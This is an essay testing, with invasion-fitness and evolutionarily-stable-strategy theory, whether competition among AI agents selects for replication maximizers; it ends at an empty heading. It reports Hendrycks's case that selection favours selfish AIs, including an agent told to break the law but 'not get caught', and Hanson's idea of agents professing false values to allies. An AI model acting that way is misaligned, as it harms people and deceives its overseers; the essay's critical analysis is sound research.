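# Invasion fitness and whether selection maximizes anything among competing AI agents

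## The claim that selection makes AI agents maximize replication

In natural selection, inherited traits become more common because their carriers survive and reproduce at higher rates than their rivals. Biologists developed the theory for living things, but its logic involves only copying, variation and competition. Writers on AI safety have therefore applied it to AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks with little supervision and that companies, users or other programs can easily copy. A common argument is that, after enough competition, the surviving agents will be those that maximize their own replication.

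Evolutionary ecology, which studies selection among organisms that share resources, offers a way to test that forecast. Its main tool is invasion fitness, the long-run growth rate of a new type while it is still too rare to affect the established population. A *type* is all agents or organisms with the same heritable traits. An individual's *environment* is everything outside it that affects its survival and copying, including the effects of its competitors. A population therefore helps shape the conditions in which it grows. Ecologists call this loop *feedback*, and it causes most of the problems with the forecast.

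### The argument in steps

1. AI agents make copies of themselves, or people copy them.
2. The copies differ in their traits.
3. Later copies inherit traits from earlier ones.
4. Some types leave more copies than others.
5. In the end, therefore, the remaining agents maximize replication.

Steps 2 to 4 restate three conditions for natural selection that the geneticist Richard Lewontin drew from Darwin in *The Units of Selection* (1970): individuals vary, variants survive and reproduce at different rates, and parents and offspring resemble each other in how much they contribute to later generations. A population of fifty type A agents and fifty type B agents meets all three if each A makes two copies and shuts down, each B makes three and shuts down, and every copy keeps its parent's type. The next generation has 100 As and 150 Bs, so B's share rises from 50% to 60%. One generation later it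 is 69%. If the copies instead took either type at random with equal probability, B's share would stay at about 50% however many copies each B made.

*Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) reports that researchers still debate whether people will keep directing the evolution of AI. But even if steps 1 to 4 are granted, step 5 needs further support. Those steps show that B's share of the population grows because B makes more copies of itself than A does. They don't show that any quantity reaches a maximum or keeps rising, or what a B agent is trying to do.

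### What Hendrycks claims

The best-known form of the argument is more careful than step 5. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023), of the Center for AI Safety, argued that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour. He also argued that it may become a dominant force in AI development, because competition between companies and between militaries wears down the safety measures that would otherwise decide which agents spread. He concluded that the most influential future agents will probably be selfish.

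Hendrycks gives the example of a careful company that tells its AI agent never to break the law, while a less careful rival tells its own agent not to get caught. The rival's agent has all the law-abiding agent's options and more, so it will tend to do better and spread. Neither agent has to copy itself to spread. Hendrycks counts imitation, the modification of existing models and the reuse of successful designs as inheritance, since the mathematics of selection requires only that later versions resemble earlier ones.

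Hendrycks also argued that the mechanisms by which altruism evolves in animals will not protect people. Returning favours benefits an AI only while people have something to offer it, and a tendency to favour relatives would lead AIs to favour other AIs. This part of his case is open to challenge. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) models AI behaviour that serves people but reduces the AI's replication. In the model, selection favours full alignment if people's rewards, discounted for how poorly people target the agents that helped, at least make up for that reduction. Much then depends on whether people will still have anything worth offering AIs, which Hendrycks doubts.

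Hendrycks used "selfish" in a technical sense, for behaviour that increases the spread of an agent's own information, often at the expense of others. An AI that puts someone out of work by automating their job can count as selfish even if it has no idea what a human being is. He wrote that AIs "need not intend to maximize their fitness", though selection can make them behave as if they did. He also separated selfishness from the drives people tend to associate with it. An agent that hoards power may do worse than one that uses its resources to make allies, and an agent that sacrifices itself for close relatives may spread more of its information than one that preserves itself.

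Step 5 goes beyond this in two ways. First, Hendrycks gave selfish types an advantage over other types, and step 5 turns that advantage into a maximum. Second, he described behaviour, but many readers will take step 5 to describe a goal. Hendrycks (2024), a set of lecture slides with the same title, does include the line "a fitness maximizer is a dangerous agent". The line is a counterpart to the paperclip maximizer of earlier writing on AI risk, an imagined AI that pursues one pointless objective to the extreme. The slides again define selfishness by behaviour.

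### Counting copies

"Maximizing replication" could refer to at least two quantities, both defined for a stated, constant environment. The growth rate *r* is the net growth per individual per unit of time. *R0* is the average number of copies an individual makes over its lifetime. *Why there are so many definitions of fitness in models* (Smith, Doulcier and colleagues, 2026) works through a case with a birth rate of 0.2 and a death rate of 0.1. If the unit of time is a day, an agent with these rates runs for ten days on average and makes 0.2 copies a day. So *R0* = 0.2 / 0.1 = 2 copies per lifetime, and *r* = 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1 per day.

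R0 and growth rate can rank types differently, because R0 doesn't account for how soon an agent makes its copies. Suppose an agent of type C makes two copies after one day and shuts down, while an agent of type D makes three copies after two days and shuts down. R0 is 2 for C and 3 for D, but C grows faster, at a rate of 0.69 per day compared with 0.55 for D. After six days, a single C has become 64 agents through six doublings, and a single D has become 27 through three triplings.

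Both measures assume that the environment stays the same, but competitors change it. Under *density dependence*, growth rates change with the total number of competitors. For example, the agents with a copying rate of 0.2 and a shutdown rate of 0.1 might share servers on which each agent lowers everyone's copying rate by 0.0001. With 500 agents running, the copying rate is 0.15 and the population grows by 0.05 per agent per day. With 1,000 agents, the copying rate falls to 0.1, equal to the shutdown rate, and growth stops. Smith and colleagues note that all biological populations are density regulated.

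Under *frequency dependence*, which type does better depends on the mix of types present. For example, a population of 1,000 trading agents might contain some that do their own research and others that imitate the researchers' trades. When imitators make up a tenth of the population, they have plenty to imitate, and each leaves 1.4 copies a month while each researcher leaves 1.1. When they make up nine tenths, they crowd into the same few trades, and each leaves 0.9 copies while each researcher still leaves 1.1. The population size is the same in both cases, so density does not cause the reversal.

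### Three meanings of "selection maximizes"

Someone who writes that selection maximizes something may mean any of three claims:

- (a) the population's average growth rises;
- (b) some fixed score picks the winner;
- (c) the surviving agents themselves aim at replication.

Claim (a) owes much of its appeal to a theorem of the geneticist R. A. Fisher, under which the increase in a population's mean fitness equals the genetic variance in fitness. Because variance is never negative, the theorem seemed to imply that populations always become better adapted, as *Evolutionarily stable strategy analysis and its links to demography and genetics* recounts. But Fisher's equation covers only the direct effect of selection and omits how the resulting change in competitors affects everyone's fitness. *The purpose of adaptation* gives the example of a population in which each individual does better by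 behaving selfishly. Selection favours the most selfish, all individuals then live among more selfish neighbours, and average fitness falls. Claim (a) can also fail among AIs that design their own successors. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) shows that fitness in such a lineage need not rise and may converge to zero. Its proof that fitness reaches its maximum requires the extra assumptions that fitness has an upper bound and that every AI has some minimum chance of producing a "locked" copy of itself.

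For (b), each type must have a fixed score, such as its growth rate on empty servers or the computing power it needs per task. One could then predict the winner by comparing scores, without running the competition. Metz, Mylius and Diekmann (2008), in *When does evolution optimize?*, concluded that this method works only when the feedback between population and environment is "of a particularly simple kind". It already fails for the imitators and researchers, since no pair of fixed scores can put imitators ahead in one mix and behind in the other.

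The economist Robin Hanson (2021) states (c) most clearly in *On Evolved Values*. He predicted that with enough further evolution our descendants, "biological or artificial", will know that they simply value having more descendants. He argued that evolved creatures already act roughly as if they valued this, but through a complicated mix of habits and desires, and that a simple, explicit aim should be better at picking out the right action in varied environments. Steps 1 to 4 do not supply this premise about how minds work best. Hanson later withdrew part of the prediction in *More On Evolved Values*. He now thought that agents may hold the aim internally while the part of them that deals with others professes different values to attract allies.

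The three claims are independent, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others. Bacteria in a flask might follow a fixed score exactly, as in (b), without aiming at anything. Trading agents might all aim at replication, as in (c), but if the best way to replicate depends on what the others are doing, (b) fails. Average growth can also rise, as in (a), without a fixed score. Suppose two types of agent use incompatible message formats, and each agent leaves one copy plus a bonus equal to its own type's share of the population. At shares of 60% and 40%, the types leave 1.6 and 1.4 copies per agent, an average of 1.52. The more common type takes over and the average climbs towards 2. If the starting shares were reversed, the other type would take over, so no fixed score for each type can determine which one wins.

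### Why growth stops on finite resources

A more basic obstacle to claim (a) is that growth cannot continue indefinitely. *The stagnation paradox* (Kokko, 2021) illustrates this with the "Darwinian demon", an imaginary organism that matures at birth, lives forever and reproduces at an infinite rate. Its copies would immediately fill the universe. Since this has not happened, something in the environment must limit every real organism.

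AI agents are subject to the same arithmetic. At r = 0.1 per day, one agent becomes a billion in about 207 days and a billion billion in another 207. Each needs processor time and electricity, which someone has to pay for. If the agents pay by selling services, every additional seller divides the customers' spending further. People compete for these resources too. TechRadar's *Experts warn that evolving AI is like an invasive species*, an article about *Evolvable AI* by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, lists energy, computing power and data as things that AI systems already share with humanity. New data centres only postpone the limit. If the supply of computing power doubled every year, the number of agents with fixed needs could grow at an average rate of at most 0.0019 per day, and the pace of construction would set that figure, whatever the agents were like.

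On a fixed supply, then, a type whose numbers have settled has an average growth of zero. If its growth were positive, its numbers would rise until shortage slowed the copying. If it were negative, they would fall until the shortage eased or the type died out. The same is true of better competitors. Kokko takes an ancestral type and an evolved type that is 70% fitter, puts a million of each into an environment that can hold two million, and lets them compete for one round. The evolved type grows to 1,259,260 and the ancestor shrinks to 740,740, a ratio of 1.7. Applying the same rule to later rounds gives the following results.

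| Start of round | Share of evolved type | Copies per evolved individual | Copies per ancestral individual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 1.26 | 0.74 |
| 6 | 93.4% | 1.03 | 0.60 |
| 11 | 99.5% | 1.00 | 0.59 |
| Ancestor gone | 100% | 1.00 | none left |

In every round an evolved individual leaves 1.7 times as many copies as an ancestral one, so a fixed score does pick the winner here, as (b) requires. But the number of copies an evolved individual leaves falls towards one, because more and more of its competitors are of its own kind. Once the ancestor has gone, each individual on average only replaces itself, so r = 0 and R0 = 1, the same values as in the ancestral population before the evolved type appeared. Claim (a) is therefore false in this case, even though selection acted throughout and the better competitor won.

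## Invasion fitness, the growth rate of a rare newcomer

Once a population's numbers have settled, its average growth is zero whichever type has won, so average growth can't be used to predict which type would win next. Evolutionary ecologists therefore ask whether a few individuals of a new type would increase or decrease in number if they arrived. That depends on the new type's traits and on the conditions the established type has created.

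### The definition

Let ρ(X, E) be the long-run average growth rate, per individual, of type X in environment E. In a constant environment, ρ equals r. For an agent that sells its work, E includes the price buyers pay, which depends on how many other agents are selling.

A *resident* is a type that is already established and whose numbers have settled. A *newcomer* is a type that is still too rare to affect the environment (biologists usually say "mutant" or "invader"). If resident X creates the environment E_X, the invasion fitness of newcomer Y is

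s_X(Y) = ρ(Y, E_X).

If s_X(Y) is positive, the newcomer can spread. If it is negative, the newcomer dies out.

A resident's own invasion fitness is zero, s_X(X) = 0, because its numbers have settled. Gyllenberg, Metz and Service (2011) show in *When do optimisation arguments make evolutionary sense?* that the same holds for each type when several are resident together. The result assumes that conditions have no lasting trend. If the supply of computing power kept growing, residents could grow along with it, and a newcomer would have to grow faster than they do to increase its share.

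Writing E into the formula clears up a confusion that Metz and colleagues found in the biological literature. Authors would state that selection maximizes R0 and then add that density dependence keeps R0 equal to 1. Both statements can be true because the first concerns a newcomer's R0 and the second concerns a resident's. A resident has an R0 of 1 in the environment it has created, but a newcomer there can have an R0 above or below 1, and selection acts on the difference.

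### How it relates to other measures of fitness

The idea has roots in the biologist W. D. Hamilton's search for "unbeatable" sex ratios and in John Maynard Smith and George Price's 1973 use of game theory to study animal conflict. Metz, Nisbet and Geritz (1992) gave it a general form in *How Should We Define ‘Fitness’ for General Ecological Scenarios?* They argued that a decade or two of seemingly unrelated models had all relied on the growth rate of an initially rare mutant. They wrote that "there is no general sense in which evolution ‘maximizes fitness’", although many special rules about what selection maximizes follow from invasion fitness under simplifying assumptions.

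Smith and colleagues divide measures of fitness into those that a modeller assigns and those that the modeller then derives. They say a modeller should assign rates of birth, death and growth to each kind of individual in each environment. Invasion fitness is derived from those rates, as the growth rate r of a type when it is rare and the residents have set the environment. Smith and colleagues do not claim that natural selection maximizes fitness under any of the definitions they review.

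R0 can replace invasion fitness when the environment is constant and we only need to know whether a newcomer will spread. Gyllenberg and colleagues show that r is positive exactly when R0 is above 1. In the earlier example, r and R0 ranked types C and D in opposite orders, but both types would grow by either measure.

Population genetics, the study of how the frequencies of gene variants change, mostly uses a different measure, relative fitness. *Fitness* (Metz, 2008) describes this measure as suited to short-term changes in relative frequencies under heavily simplified ecological conditions, and invasion fitness as suited to long-term evolution through repeated invasions. Many genetic models assign each type a relative fitness, such as 1.7 for Kokko's evolved type and 1 for its ancestor, and take the total population size as given. Selection in such a model cannot change population density,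 so the model omits the feedback that determines the outcome in the next example.

### Fast agents and frugal agents

Suppose that agents sell their work at a price p and spend their profits on running more copies of themselves. A type's growth rate per month is

r = e(p − c),

where c is its break-even price and e measures how quickly it turns a profit into copies. The fast type has e = 2 and c = 0.5. The frugal type has e = 1 and c = 0.3, so it copies itself more slowly but can survive on less.

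| Price | Growth of fast type | Growth of frugal type |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (few sellers) | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 0.5 (fast type resident) | 0 | 0.2 |
| 0.3 (frugal type resident) | −0.4 | 0 |

In a market with few sellers, the fast type grows faster than the frugal type. But each additional agent lowers the price, and the fast type stops growing when the price reaches 0.5 and its profit is zero. A frugal newcomer still makes a profit at that price. Its invasion fitness is 1 × (0.5 − 0.3) = +0.2, so its numbers double about every three and a half months. When the frugal type is resident, the price is 0.3, and a fast newcomer has an invasion fitness of 2 × (0.3 − 0.5) = −0.4, so its numbers halve in less than two months.

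The frugal type therefore replaces the fast type, however the price changes along the way. Let F be the number of fast agents and G the number of frugal ones. The growth rate of F minus twice the growth rate of G is 2(p − 0.5) − 2(p − 0.3) = −0.4, which does not depend on the price p. The ratio F/G² thus shrinks by a third every month. Since the market can support only a limited number of frugal agents, F must fall towards zero.

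The early results of such a competition are misleading. Suppose the price is 1 in an empty market and falls by 0.001 with each agent, and the competition starts with one agent of each type. If we ignore chance, fast agents make up about four fifths of the population after six and a half months, when the price reaches 0.7. The two types are equally common at about 14 months. After two years, at most 33 fast agents are left among several hundred frugal ones. Someone who compared the types in an empty market, or stopped watching after half a year, would wrongly conclude that the fast type wins.

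This is an instance of a general result in the 1992 paper by Metz and colleagues, with price taking the place of food. The result is that if a single food resource limits a stable population, and more food means more offspring per lifetime, types that can persist on less food can always invade.

### The procedure

The same calculation works for any pair of types:

1. Let resident X live alone until its numbers settle.
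2. Read off the environment E_X. With the fast type as resident, this is a price of 0.5.
3. Add a few individuals of type Y and compute their growth rate in E_X, as though their arrival changed nothing.
4. If the rate is negative, Y disappears and X remains. If it is positive, swap the roles and compute how X would grow as a rare type in E_Y.
5. If X would shrink there, Y replaces it and becomes the new resident. Return to step 1 with the next newcomer.

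Step 3 treats the environment as fixed, even though competitors are part of the environment and the newcomers will become competitors if they succeed. Metz and colleagues call this a "mental somersault". The justification is that a handful of newcomers among thousands of residents has almost no effect on the price or on anything else.

Step 4 requires the second calculation because a positive growth rate shows only that the newcomer can increase from low numbers. Geritz, Kisdi and colleagues (1998) describe the possible outcomes in *Evolutionarily singular strategies and the adaptive growth and branching*. If s_X(Y) is positive and s_Y(X) is negative, Y spreads and X cannot recover once it is rare, so Y takes over. If both are positive, neither type can eliminate the other, and they coexist. If both are negative, whichever type is established keeps the other out. The agents with incompatible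 message formats fall into this last case, since a rare format earns almost no bonus.

Repeating the procedure produces a sequence of residents, each able to invade its predecessor but not necessarily the residents before that. The test compares a type only with the current resident in the current environment.

### Reading a pairwise invasibility plot

Biologists summarize the results for a range of types in a *pairwise invasibility plot*. The horizontal axis gives the resident's trait and the vertical axis gives the newcomer's. Each point has a plus sign if the newcomer's invasion fitness is positive and a minus sign if it is negative.

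Suppose agents in the same kind of market differ only in how many times they check their work before delivery. Agents that never check refund many customers, and agents that check too often waste computing power. The break-even price is 0.60 with no checks, 0.40 with one, 0.30 with two, 0.35 with three and 0.50 with four. The resident drives the price down to its own break-even level, so a newcomer can invade if its break-even price is lower.

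| Newcomer's checks | Resident: 0 | Resident: 1 | Resident: 2 | Resident: 3 | Resident: 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | + | − | − | − | 0 |
| 3 | + | + | − | 0 | + |
| 2 | + | + | 0 | + | + |
| 1 | + | 0 | − | − | + |
| 0 | 0 | − | − | − | − |

Each column shows which newcomers can invade a given resident. Agents that check two or three times can invade agents that check once, but agents that check four times cannot. The diagonal from bottom left to top right is all zeros because the newcomer there is the same as the resident.

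If new types differ only slightly from the resident, only the cells next to the diagonal matter. For residents with no checks or one check, the cell just above the diagonal has a plus, so selection favours more checking. For residents with three or four checks, the plus is just below the diagonal, so selection favours less checking. The population therefore reaches two checks from either end, one step at a time. The column for two checks has no plus, so once that type is resident, none of the others can invade.

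A plot for a continuous trait has shaded regions instead of cells, so the slope of invasion fitness at the diagonal, rather than the neighbouring cells, shows which similar newcomers can invade. Write x for the resident's trait and y for the newcomer's. For small differences, s_x(y) is approximately D(x)(y − x), where D(x) is the slope of s_x(y) at y = x. If D(x) is positive, newcomers with slightly higher trait values can invade, and if it is negative, those with slightly lower values can. Where D(x) is zero, selection favours neither direction, and the curvature of s_x(y) determines what happens next.

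### Evolutionarily stable strategies and whether selection reaches them

An *evolutionarily stable strategy*, or ESS, is a type that no available newcomer can invade once it is the resident. Two checks is an ESS in the example above, and so is the frugal type when the fast type is its only rival. Whether a type is an ESS depends on which newcomers are available. If a third type broke even at a price of 0.25, it could invade the frugal type, which would then no longer be an ESS.

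Maynard Smith and Price defined the ESS by comparing payoffs, as *Evolutionarily stable strategy analysis and its links to demography and genetics* recounts. A strategy is stable if it does better against itself than any alternative does against it. If an alternative does equally well against it, the strategy is still stable as long as it does better against the alternative than the alternative does against itself. This second condition covers newcomers whose invasion fitness is exactly zero. They neither increase nor decline while they meet only residents, so whether they spread depends on their rare meetings with each other.

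Neither version of the definition guarantees that a population will ever arrive at an ESS. Suppose that x is the amount agents spend on advertising, and that a newcomer spending y has invasion fitness

s_x(y) = (y − x)(2x − y).

If nobody advertises, buyers don't look at advertisements and any spending is wasted. With x = 0 the formula gives −y², which is negative for every newcomer that advertises, so spending nothing is an ESS. But if the residents spend 1, buyers look at advertisements, and an agent gains by spending somewhat more than its rivals. A newcomer that spends 1.5 has an invasion fitness of +0.25, while one that spends 0.5 has −0.75. Once agents that spend 1.5 are resident, agents that spend 2 can invade them. From any positive starting amount, the population's spending moves further from zero.

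Larger steps don't help either. An agent that spends nothing among residents that spend 1 has an invasion fitness of −2. The population could reach zero spending only if most agents changed at once, for example because a marketplace temporarily banned advertising. Spending would stay at zero after the ban ended.

The slopes give the same answer. For this formula D(x) = x, which is zero at x = 0 and positive above it, so selection above zero favours higher spending. The curvature of s_x(y) in y is −2, so residents at zero are at a fitness peak and can resist invasion. Geritz and colleagues distinguish whether an established trait value resists newcomers from whether nearby populations move towards it by small steps. These two properties can occur in any combination. A population can even evolve towards a trait value that newcomers can then invade, in which case the population may split into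 two types.

Theorists call an ESS that small steps cannot reach, such as zero advertising, a "Garden of Eden", because no earlier population could have evolved into it. Gyllenberg and colleagues regard only ESSs that attract nearby populations as relevant predictions, and think the definition should have included this requirement from the start. Anyone making a forecast about AI agents therefore has to show that agents of some kind would be stable once they dominated, and also that a sequence of successful invasions leads there from the agents that exist now.

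### What an ESS maximizes

When a population has reached an ESS, the resident type Z still has the maximum growth rate among the available types in the environment it creates. No available type can invade Z, so s_Z(Y) is zero or less for every Y, while s_Z(Z) is exactly zero. For example, when the frugal type is resident and the price is 0.3, the frugal type's growth rate is 0 and the fast type's is −0.4.

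This statement is much weaker than it may seem. The maximum is zero, so the winning type isn't growing. The statement also holds in only one environment. At a price of 1, the fast type grows fastest, but the price wouldn't stay at 1 in a settled population, because both types would multiply and push it down.

Worse, a forecaster can't know which environment will decide the winner without already knowing the winner. Gyllenberg and colleagues describe a way around this circularity. The forecaster first finds the best type for each possible environment, which in the market is the fast type at prices above 0.7 and the frugal type at prices below 0.7. The forecaster then works out which environment each type creates as a resident, which is a price of 0.5 for the fast type and 0.3 for the frugal type. The last step is to look for a type that is best in the environment it creates. The frugal type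 meets this condition because it is the best type at 0.3, but the fast type doesn't, because the frugal type does better at 0.5.

This takes a minute with two types and one price. It can be very hard with many traits and an environment that includes prices, rivals' tactics and regulation, and there may be several solutions or none. If claim (b) holds, we can instead compute a single fixed score for each type and pick the type with the best score, which is far simpler. In the market, the break-even price is such a score, and the type with the lowest wins, but only because the agents affect each other solely through the price.

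### What the theory assumes

The theory applies to large, well-mixed populations, in which so many others affect each individual that a single newcomer's effect on its surroundings is negligible. That effect would not be negligible if a company ran each new agent in a small team made up mostly of its own copies. *Evolutionarily stable strategy analysis and its links to demography and genetics* describes an extension for populations that live in groups. The extension tracks how many groups have one newcomer, two newcomers and so on, and computes the growth of the newcomers' whole lineage, including the effect of any help they give each other.

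Copying also has to be nearly faithful. Suppose each agent of a given type makes 0.5 copies a month and shuts down at a rate of 0.3 a month, so that the type would grow at a rate of 0.2 if every copy were exact. If half of the copies came out as another type, the original type would gain only 0.25 copies a month per agent and would shrink at a rate of 0.05. Software can be copied exactly, so this condition is easier to meet for AI agents than for animals that reproduce sexually. It would fail if each "copy" were a heavily modified successor.

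New types must also arise rarely, so that one invasion ends before the next begins. According to *Stochastic individual-based models* (Bovier and Kraut, 2026), the probability that a birth produces a new type must be far below 1/(K ln K) in a population whose size is of order K. For K = 1,000, this means far fewer than one new type in 6,900 births, and for K = 1,000,000, far fewer than one in 14 million. The bound has this form because the number of births rises with K and an invasion takes a time proportional to ln K. Bovier and Kraut quote Metz's admission that the separation between invasions "holds good only rather rarely", though he thought that arguments based on it often give fair approximations. The separation may be a poor approximation for agents that developers update every week. Smith and colleagues note that the speed of an invasion matters more when several promising types spread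 at once, because the types compete with each other as well as with the resident.

A newcomer usually starts as one or a few individuals, so bad luck can eliminate it even if it is superior. If a newcomer leaves on average 1 + s offspring per lifetime, and s is small, its chance of becoming established is about 2s/σ², where σ² is the variance in the number of offspring. Here s is an advantage per lifetime, not a rate per month. With s = 0.1 and a variance of 1, the chance is about 20%. With a variance of 4, it drops to about 5%.

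The same holds when births and deaths happen at random times. Bovier and Kraut show that in a large population a newcomer's chance of establishment is its invasion fitness divided by its birth rate. If a frugal agent with an invasion fitness of 0.2 makes 0.5 copies a month and shuts down at a rate of 0.3 a month, its lineage has a 40% chance of becoming established. If it made 2 copies a month and shut down at a rate of 1.8, its invasion fitness would be the same but its chance would be only 10%. With ten independent arrivals, the chance that at least one lineage becomes established would rise to 99% in the first case and 65% in the second, so luck matters less for a design that people launch repeatedly.

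Invasion fitness and the chance of establishment can also favour different traits. Smith and colleagues simulated a plant whose seeds either germinate or stay dormant in the soil each year. Drought came in one year out of twenty, and seeds that germinated that year left no offspring. When a single type arrived at an empty site, its growth rate was highest with about 80% of seeds germinating each year. Its chance of surviving for at least 20 generations was highest with a much lower percentage, because dormant seeds protect a small population against a bad year. Over many rounds of invasion, the plants evolved a lower germination rate than the standard theory predicts. Smith and colleagues kept the populations very small, between about 25 and 80 adults, to make the effect of chance easy to see.

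Droughts are also an example of changing conditions, for which the ordinary average of growth is the wrong measure. Suppose a type's numbers multiply by 1.6 in a good month and by 0.5 in a bad one, and that the two are equally common. The type loses about 11% a month, even though the average factor is 1.05, because one good month and one bad month together multiply its numbers by 1.6 × 0.5 = 0.8. The correct measure is the geometric mean of the factors, or equivalently the average of their logarithms, which is −0.11 here. The definition of ρ as a *long-run* growth rate already accounts for this. Formulas for ρ in fluctuating environments are rare, but Metz and colleagues noted in 1992 that simulation can estimate it, since the theory guarantees a single long-run rate under broad conditions.

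*Stochastic Evolutionary Stability under Random Payoffs* (Kroumi, 2026) examines how reliable the sign of this average is for two fixed strategies in an infinite population, when payoffs vary at random from one generation to the next. A newcomer with a positive average logarithmic advantage over the resident is certain to escape from rarity, but it may not take over, because its advantage may vanish as it becomes common. If the average is exactly zero, the newcomer may die out, spread or keep its share indefinitely, depending on how both strategies fare against newcomers and how much those payoffs vary. In one example, the resident resists both pure strategies in the game, but mixtures of the two that are arbitrarily close to the resident's own strategy can escape from rarity. Some of these escapes are so slow that their expected duration is infinite, so a newcomer staying rare for a long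 time doesn't show that the resident is stable.

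## When selection maximizes a fixed quantity

In the market of fast and frugal agents, a forecaster can predict the winner by comparing two break-even prices, without simulating the competition. Under claim (b), every competition has such a shortcut. In a 1996 working paper, published in final form in 2008, Metz and colleagues worked out exactly when one exists.

They call the shortcut an *optimization principle*. It is a fixed score for each type such that selection leaves the highest-scoring type under any constraint on the available types. The score is fixed in the sense that it depends on a type's own traits and not on its competitors.

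### The condition

Let ψ(X) be the score of type X, and let φ(E) be a number that measures the quality of environment E. An optimization principle exists exactly when we can choose ψ and φ so that

sign ρ(X, E) = sign(ψ(X) + φ(E))

for every type X and every environment E that some resident can create. The sign of a number records only whether it is positive, zero or negative. A type therefore grows when its score and the quality of the environment add up to more than zero, and shrinks when they add up to less. A type may have dozens of traits, but they must all act through the single number ψ. Prices, rivals and everything else in the environment must likewise act through the single number φ.

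The market meets this condition. A type's growth rate there is e(p − c). The speed e, which sets how quickly a type grows or shrinks, is positive, so the sign of the growth rate depends only on p − c. We can therefore take ψ = −c and φ = p, and e doesn't enter the score.

### The proof

A resident X has a growth rate of zero, so its score ψ(X) and the quality of its environment φ(E_X) must add to zero. In that environment, a newcomer Y's growth rate has the same sign as ψ(Y) − ψ(X), so Y can invade exactly when its score is higher than X's. Once Y is resident, the same calculation gives X a negative growth rate, so X cannot return. Every successful invasion therefore raises the resident's score, and invasions stop when no available type has a higher one.

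An optimization principle also requires the condition, though this is less obvious. To prove it, suppose that some score works under any constraint on the available types, and allow only two types, X and Y. If Y has the higher score, Y must be able to invade X and X must be unable to invade Y, because otherwise the score would fail to predict the outcome. The sign of each type's growth in the other's environment therefore matches the sign of its score minus the other's. If we define the quality of each resident's environment as minus the resident's score, the sign condition holds for this pair, and the same argument applies to every other pair.

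All valid scores therefore rank the types in the same order. In the market, 1/c and 100 − c work as well as −c. A score that rewards speed can't work in general, because it would sometimes rank a faster type above one with a lower break-even price.

The condition also gives pairwise invasibility plots a shape that Metz and colleagues describe as easily recognizable. Y can invade X exactly when X cannot invade Y, so each cell has the opposite sign to its mirror image across the diagonal. The plot for agents that check their work has this shape. For example, agents that check three times can invade agents that check once, but not the reverse. If any two types can each invade the other, or can each keep the other out, no optimization principle exists. But a plot with the right symmetry doesn't prove that one exists, because three types could still invade each other in a cycle.

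### Better competitors, worse environments

Because φ(E_X) = −ψ(X), the quality of the environment falls whenever the score rises. In the earlier example, the price falls from 0.60 to 0.40 and then 0.30 as agents evolve from no checks to one and then two. Metz and colleagues call φ a *pessimization principle*, or "Verelendungs principle" after the German word for impoverishment. It measures environmental quality, and selection drives it to its lowest possible value. An optimization principle exists exactly when a pessimization principle does, since changing the sign of one produces the other.

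In an example from the working paper, birds compete for nest sites. Only birds with a site breed, and each spring the survivors of the winter draw lots for the sites. Suppose that there are 100 sites, that half of all birds survive the winter, and that a breeding bird raises three young. The population settles at 200 birds in spring, so half of them get a site. Birds of a new type gather more food and raise five young. Each leaves on average 1.5 birds to the next spring, so they take over, and the population grows to 300. Now only a third of the birds get a site, so each has a smaller chance of breeding in a given year and still only replaces itself on average, despite gathering more food.

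Conditions in this example declined as the population grew by half, though the growth may look like progress. The number of birds and the shortage of sites both measure that decline. Metz and colleagues show that selection maximizes population size when the population affects individuals only through its total density, which lowers their survival or reproduction. If the population affects individuals only by depleting one resource, selection minimizes the amount of that resource left over.

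One of the two functions may have no usable formula even when the other is known. Suppose birds without a site survive to try again, and winters vary in severity. A bird's ability to gather food is still a valid score, so a matching measure of environmental quality must exist, but Metz and colleagues state that it can't be written explicitly.

### Why the score must work under any constraint

Without the words "under any constraint", claim (b) would be true of any competition with a known winner. Once we know that agents that check their work twice win, we can give them one point and everyone else none. Selection then "maximizes" points, but the score contains no information beyond the result we used to construct it.

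A more elaborate score can be just as uninformative. Suppose agents that check zero, one, two, three or four times get 2, 3, 4, 2 and 0 points respectively. If new types differ from the resident by only one check, every successful invasion raises the score. Now suppose no agents can check exactly twice. The score predicts that agents checking once will win, but agents checking three times replace them because their break-even price is lower, 0.35 against 0.40. The break-even price predicts the winner correctly whichever types we remove.

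A Lyapunov function is a quantity that moves in only one direction as a process unfolds. *When does evolution Optimise?*, a set of lecture slides by Metz, Mylius and Diekmann, points out that every optimization principle is a Lyapunov function for the sequence of invasions, but the reverse is not always true. An optimization principle must work for every possible set of types in the same ecology, while a Lyapunov function need only work for one set. A forecaster needs the stronger property because nobody knows in advance which AI agents developers will build.

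### When selection maximizes r or R0

The argument for replication-maximizing agents usually treats growth rate or the number of copies as the quantity that selection maximizes. Either can be valid, but each requires a different kind of crowding. Let E_V be the environment before any population has changed it (Metz and colleagues call it the "virgin" environment).

Suppose first that crowding adds the same death rate μ(E) to every type. Then

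r(X, E) = r(X, E_V) − μ(E).

This has the required form, with ψ(X) = r(X, E_V) and φ(E) = −μ(E). Selection therefore leaves the type whose growth rate r is highest in the unfilled environment. Any other fixed environment would give the same ranking, because crowding subtracts the same amount from every type's growth rate.

Now suppose that crowding multiplies every type's lifetime output by the same factor φ(E):

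R0(X, E) = φ(E) × R0(X, E_V).

A type grows when its R0 is above 1, that is, when ln R0(X, E_V) + ln φ(E) is above zero. This again has the required form, so selection leaves the type whose R0 is highest in the unfilled environment. Metz and colleagues note that this happens when crowding and the evolving traits affect different stages of life. For example, crowding might determine what fraction of new copies find a server, while the traits determine how many copies a running agent makes.

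Type C (two copies after one day) and type D (three copies after two days), which rank in opposite orders by r and R0, show that which type persists depends on how crowding acts. If crowding removes agents of both types at an equal rate, a population of Cs grows until the removal rate reaches 0.69 per day. Only a quarter of newly arrived Ds then survive the two days until they copy themselves, so a D leaves 0.75 copies on average and type D dies out. If crowding instead prevents some new copies from starting, a population of Ds fills the servers until only one copy in three can start. A newly arrived C then leaves 2/3 of a copy on average, and type C dies out. In a population of Cs, half of all copies can start, so a newly arrived D leaves 1.5 copies on average and type D spreads.

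Metz and colleagues say that evolution "just maximises" the growth rate r if the environment can change each type's r but not how the types rank by r. Formally, we must be able to write r(X, E) = α(r(X, E₀), E), where E₀ is any fixed environment and the function α increases with its first argument. The condition for R0 is the same, with ln R0 in place of r. Price feedback violates this condition for r, because the fast type has the higher r above a price of 0.7 and the frugal type has the higher r below it.

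### Boom and bust

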